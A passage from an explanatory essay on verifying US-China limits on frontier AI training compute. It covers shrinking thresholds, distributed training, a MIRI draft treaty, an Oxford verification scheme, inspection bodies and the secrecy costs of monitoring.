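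Governments could lower the threshold every year. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years, and inspectors would have many more companies and buildings to watch. Governments could instead slow the efficiency gains by restricting research, which is much more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, covering both secret projects and laboratories that governments already know about. Barnett adds that controls on human researchers would lose much of their effect once AI systems could do the research.

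Distributed training also makes a limit harder to verify. Developers usually put the chips for a large run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If developers can divide the work among distant sites, a 29,000-chip run could take place in 29 buildings with 1,000 chips each, or on computers rented from several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to keep each part below the reporting limit. It cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between chips, and warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

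Splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a good chip registry would still help. Governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet companies to look for unusual traffic between them, as Barnett suggests, though he thinks a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

Developers also use compute after the initial training. A company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and then use another 5 × 10^25 to teach it to reason or write software. Neither stage exceeds the limit by itself, but the total of 1.4 × 10^26 does. An agreement could close that gap by adding the stages together. Compute used to run a finished model is harder to deal with. Many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a model can do more without any further training. This may have to happen in data centres that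 inspectors already watch if it takes many chips, but a rule on training will miss it if it takes only a few.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their report contains a full draft treaty, with thresholds much lower than the one in the example:

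- Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

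The ban starts at a hundredth of the level in the example. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, and because they expect algorithms to improve before governments sign an agreement.

The treaty would also require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running efficiently, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But if a hundred groups of 16 could train together without much loss of speed, they would reach 10^24 in about a week. The draft counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so training this way would be illegal, but the definition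 doesn't make it easy to detect. Its drafters admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

Each member would have to list its chips within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. That check is simple, but the owner would lose all income from the chips while they were off.

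The thresholds could change without a new treaty, as the schedules in the Montreal Protocol can. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower them at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could veto a permanent change.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this soon. They describe a series of smaller steps, including an early one in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs, much as in Daley's example.

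### What the Oxford study found

Harack and colleagues tried to reach conclusions that would hold even if the technology developed in ways that made inspection harder. They assumed that developers could spread training across small data centres with little loss, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

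Even so, they found that governments could already verify some kinds of agreement, such as one to pool money and chips for a shared project. They judged that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification of AI in weapons, because weapons move around and their owners guard them closely. Their third finding was that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky.

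One plan for data centres is meant to let two governments verify each other's compliance without revealing secrets. While a developer trains a model, its equipment produces a short code from the data, a fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The developer then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the two governments have built and guard together. Software there checks that the data match the fingerprint and tests whether the training run followed the rules. Only the result leaves the centre, so neither government sees the other's model. The fingerprints could come from security features in the chips or from devices on the network.

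This is the most promising answer so far to the trade-off between transparency and security, but no government has built such a data centre. The two governments would have to agree on where to put it, and it would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The five years are also a long time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 120 chips could do by the end what 29,000 do now. The Oxford plan might still check every declared computer by then, but it would not find 120 hidden chips.

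### Who should do the inspecting?

In 2026, at a workshop of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 verification measures from 33 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, as American and Soviet inspectors did at Votkinsk and in Utah. In treaties with many members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors almost half the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often.

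An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore normally rely on American and Chinese inspectors. Two-country treaties also contain all ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means. A similar clause could bar either government from disguising a data centre's heat or power lines.

But chips in other countries can also train models, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation. It would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. The automatic trigger is a response to the chemical weapons treaty, under which no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. But members would have to agree beforehand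 on what counted as an anomaly, and accept false alarms.

The organisation might also struggle to hire staff, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) came first with 59, the INF Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on the most dangerous weapons scored only 14 points more on average than those on less dangerous ones. The researchers think politics explains the differences better than the danger of the weapons does, because Washington and Moscow had similar forces and similar reasons to demand strict checks. The scores measure how thorough the checks were, not whether the treaties worked, and they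 depend on weights the researchers chose.

They conclude that AI companies and governments will accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to models and data. In Daley's example, the two governments would then get the declarations but little of the access they needed to check them.

### Can inspectors tell civilian from military AI?

Governments might accept a limit more easily if it exempted military AI, but inspectors would then have to tell military from civilian work. Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, so inspectors have to examine it closely to know what it is for. Fermenters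 are often in factories full of commercial secrets, which a close inspection can reveal.

A large AI data centre is as easy to spot as a missile base, but the same chips may serve office workers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No instrument can show whether an AI model will cause harm. They also describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, which mean that a model's purpose may be undecided when its developer trains it.

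A rule based on training compute doesn't require deciding whether a model is military or civilian, because it applies to any run of 10^26 FLOP. But the armed forces then have to declare their runs too. If the agreement exempted military sites, a government could hide a run by moving it to one.

Barnett lists refusing to open military data centres to inspectors as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Under the MIRI draft, these sites would have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, though its drafters admit that other members may think this unfair. Harack and colleagues want researchers to study data centres built into containers, which inspectors would check before the armed forces moved them to a secret location. More simply, governments could start building AI data centres away from other secret equipment before any agreement exists.

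### What monitoring would expose

Disclosure would mostly burden companies and agencies whose cooperation is necessary for an agreement. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and other developers could reveal how they organise training, which Daley calls a laboratory's most valuable industrial process. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba could reveal who rents their computers and how much spare capacity they have. Nvidia and Huawei might have to show how their chips' security features work and hand over sales records.

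Verification could also reveal which data centres the armed forces and intelligence services use and how quickly they could obtain more computing power. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably have to help maintain the chip registry, although in 2025 it could not keep up with licence applications. Intelligence agencies would have to search for the other country's hidden sites while protecting their own government's secrets from foreign inspectors.

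Daley argues that better monitoring could make these fears worse. A rival could combine even a monthly report of total chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a company will finish its next model. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can store today's data and analyse them with better systems in ten years.

One account describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better instruments do not necessarily end the loop, because they detect more cheating but also reveal more secrets.

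In the dispute over muffled nuclear tests, each side chose the assumptions about geology and engineering that suited it. An opponent of a limit on AI could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Some of these objections would point to real defects, and legislators would find it hard to tell which.

### Replies to the argument

The Oxford scheme is one reply, because its neutral data centre would release only the result of each check. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what the check itself reveals, but points out that they cannot stop a rival from drawing conclusions from other sources. However, a rival can already study satellite pictures and job advertisements without an agreement, so the fair measure of an agreement's risk is how much more it would let the rival learn.

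In his earlier study of nuclear verification, Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, information at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. But he thinks AI agreements would be as manageable to verify only if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, which they have not yet done.

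In the INF talks, Washington scaled back its own demands for inspection once Moscow had accepted them. People who want to see more of a rival's data centres may likewise ask for less once the same rules apply to their own. Legislators would be less likely to do so, because they have fewer secrets of their own to protect.

The two governments could also decide in advance how much cheating they can tolerate. They might require a 90 percent chance of detecting any run above 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. A hidden room with 100 chips would then not be a reason to reject the agreement today, because it would take 79 years to complete such a run. Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty similarly, saying that hidden missiles would soon be of little military use. A published standard would make it harder for opponents to keep raising their demands, although each improvement in algorithms would give them a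 legitimate reason to reopen it.

Daley's own remedies are meant only to slow the loop. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, and experts to measure how much each tool reveals when a rival combines its results with other data. He also wants companies, agencies and independent scientists to test the tools together before governments commit themselves to positions. The scientists who developed monitoring for the comprehensive test ban did this, but it took them two decades. In AI, the number of chips needed for the run in the example could fall from 29,000 to about 3,200 in just two years.
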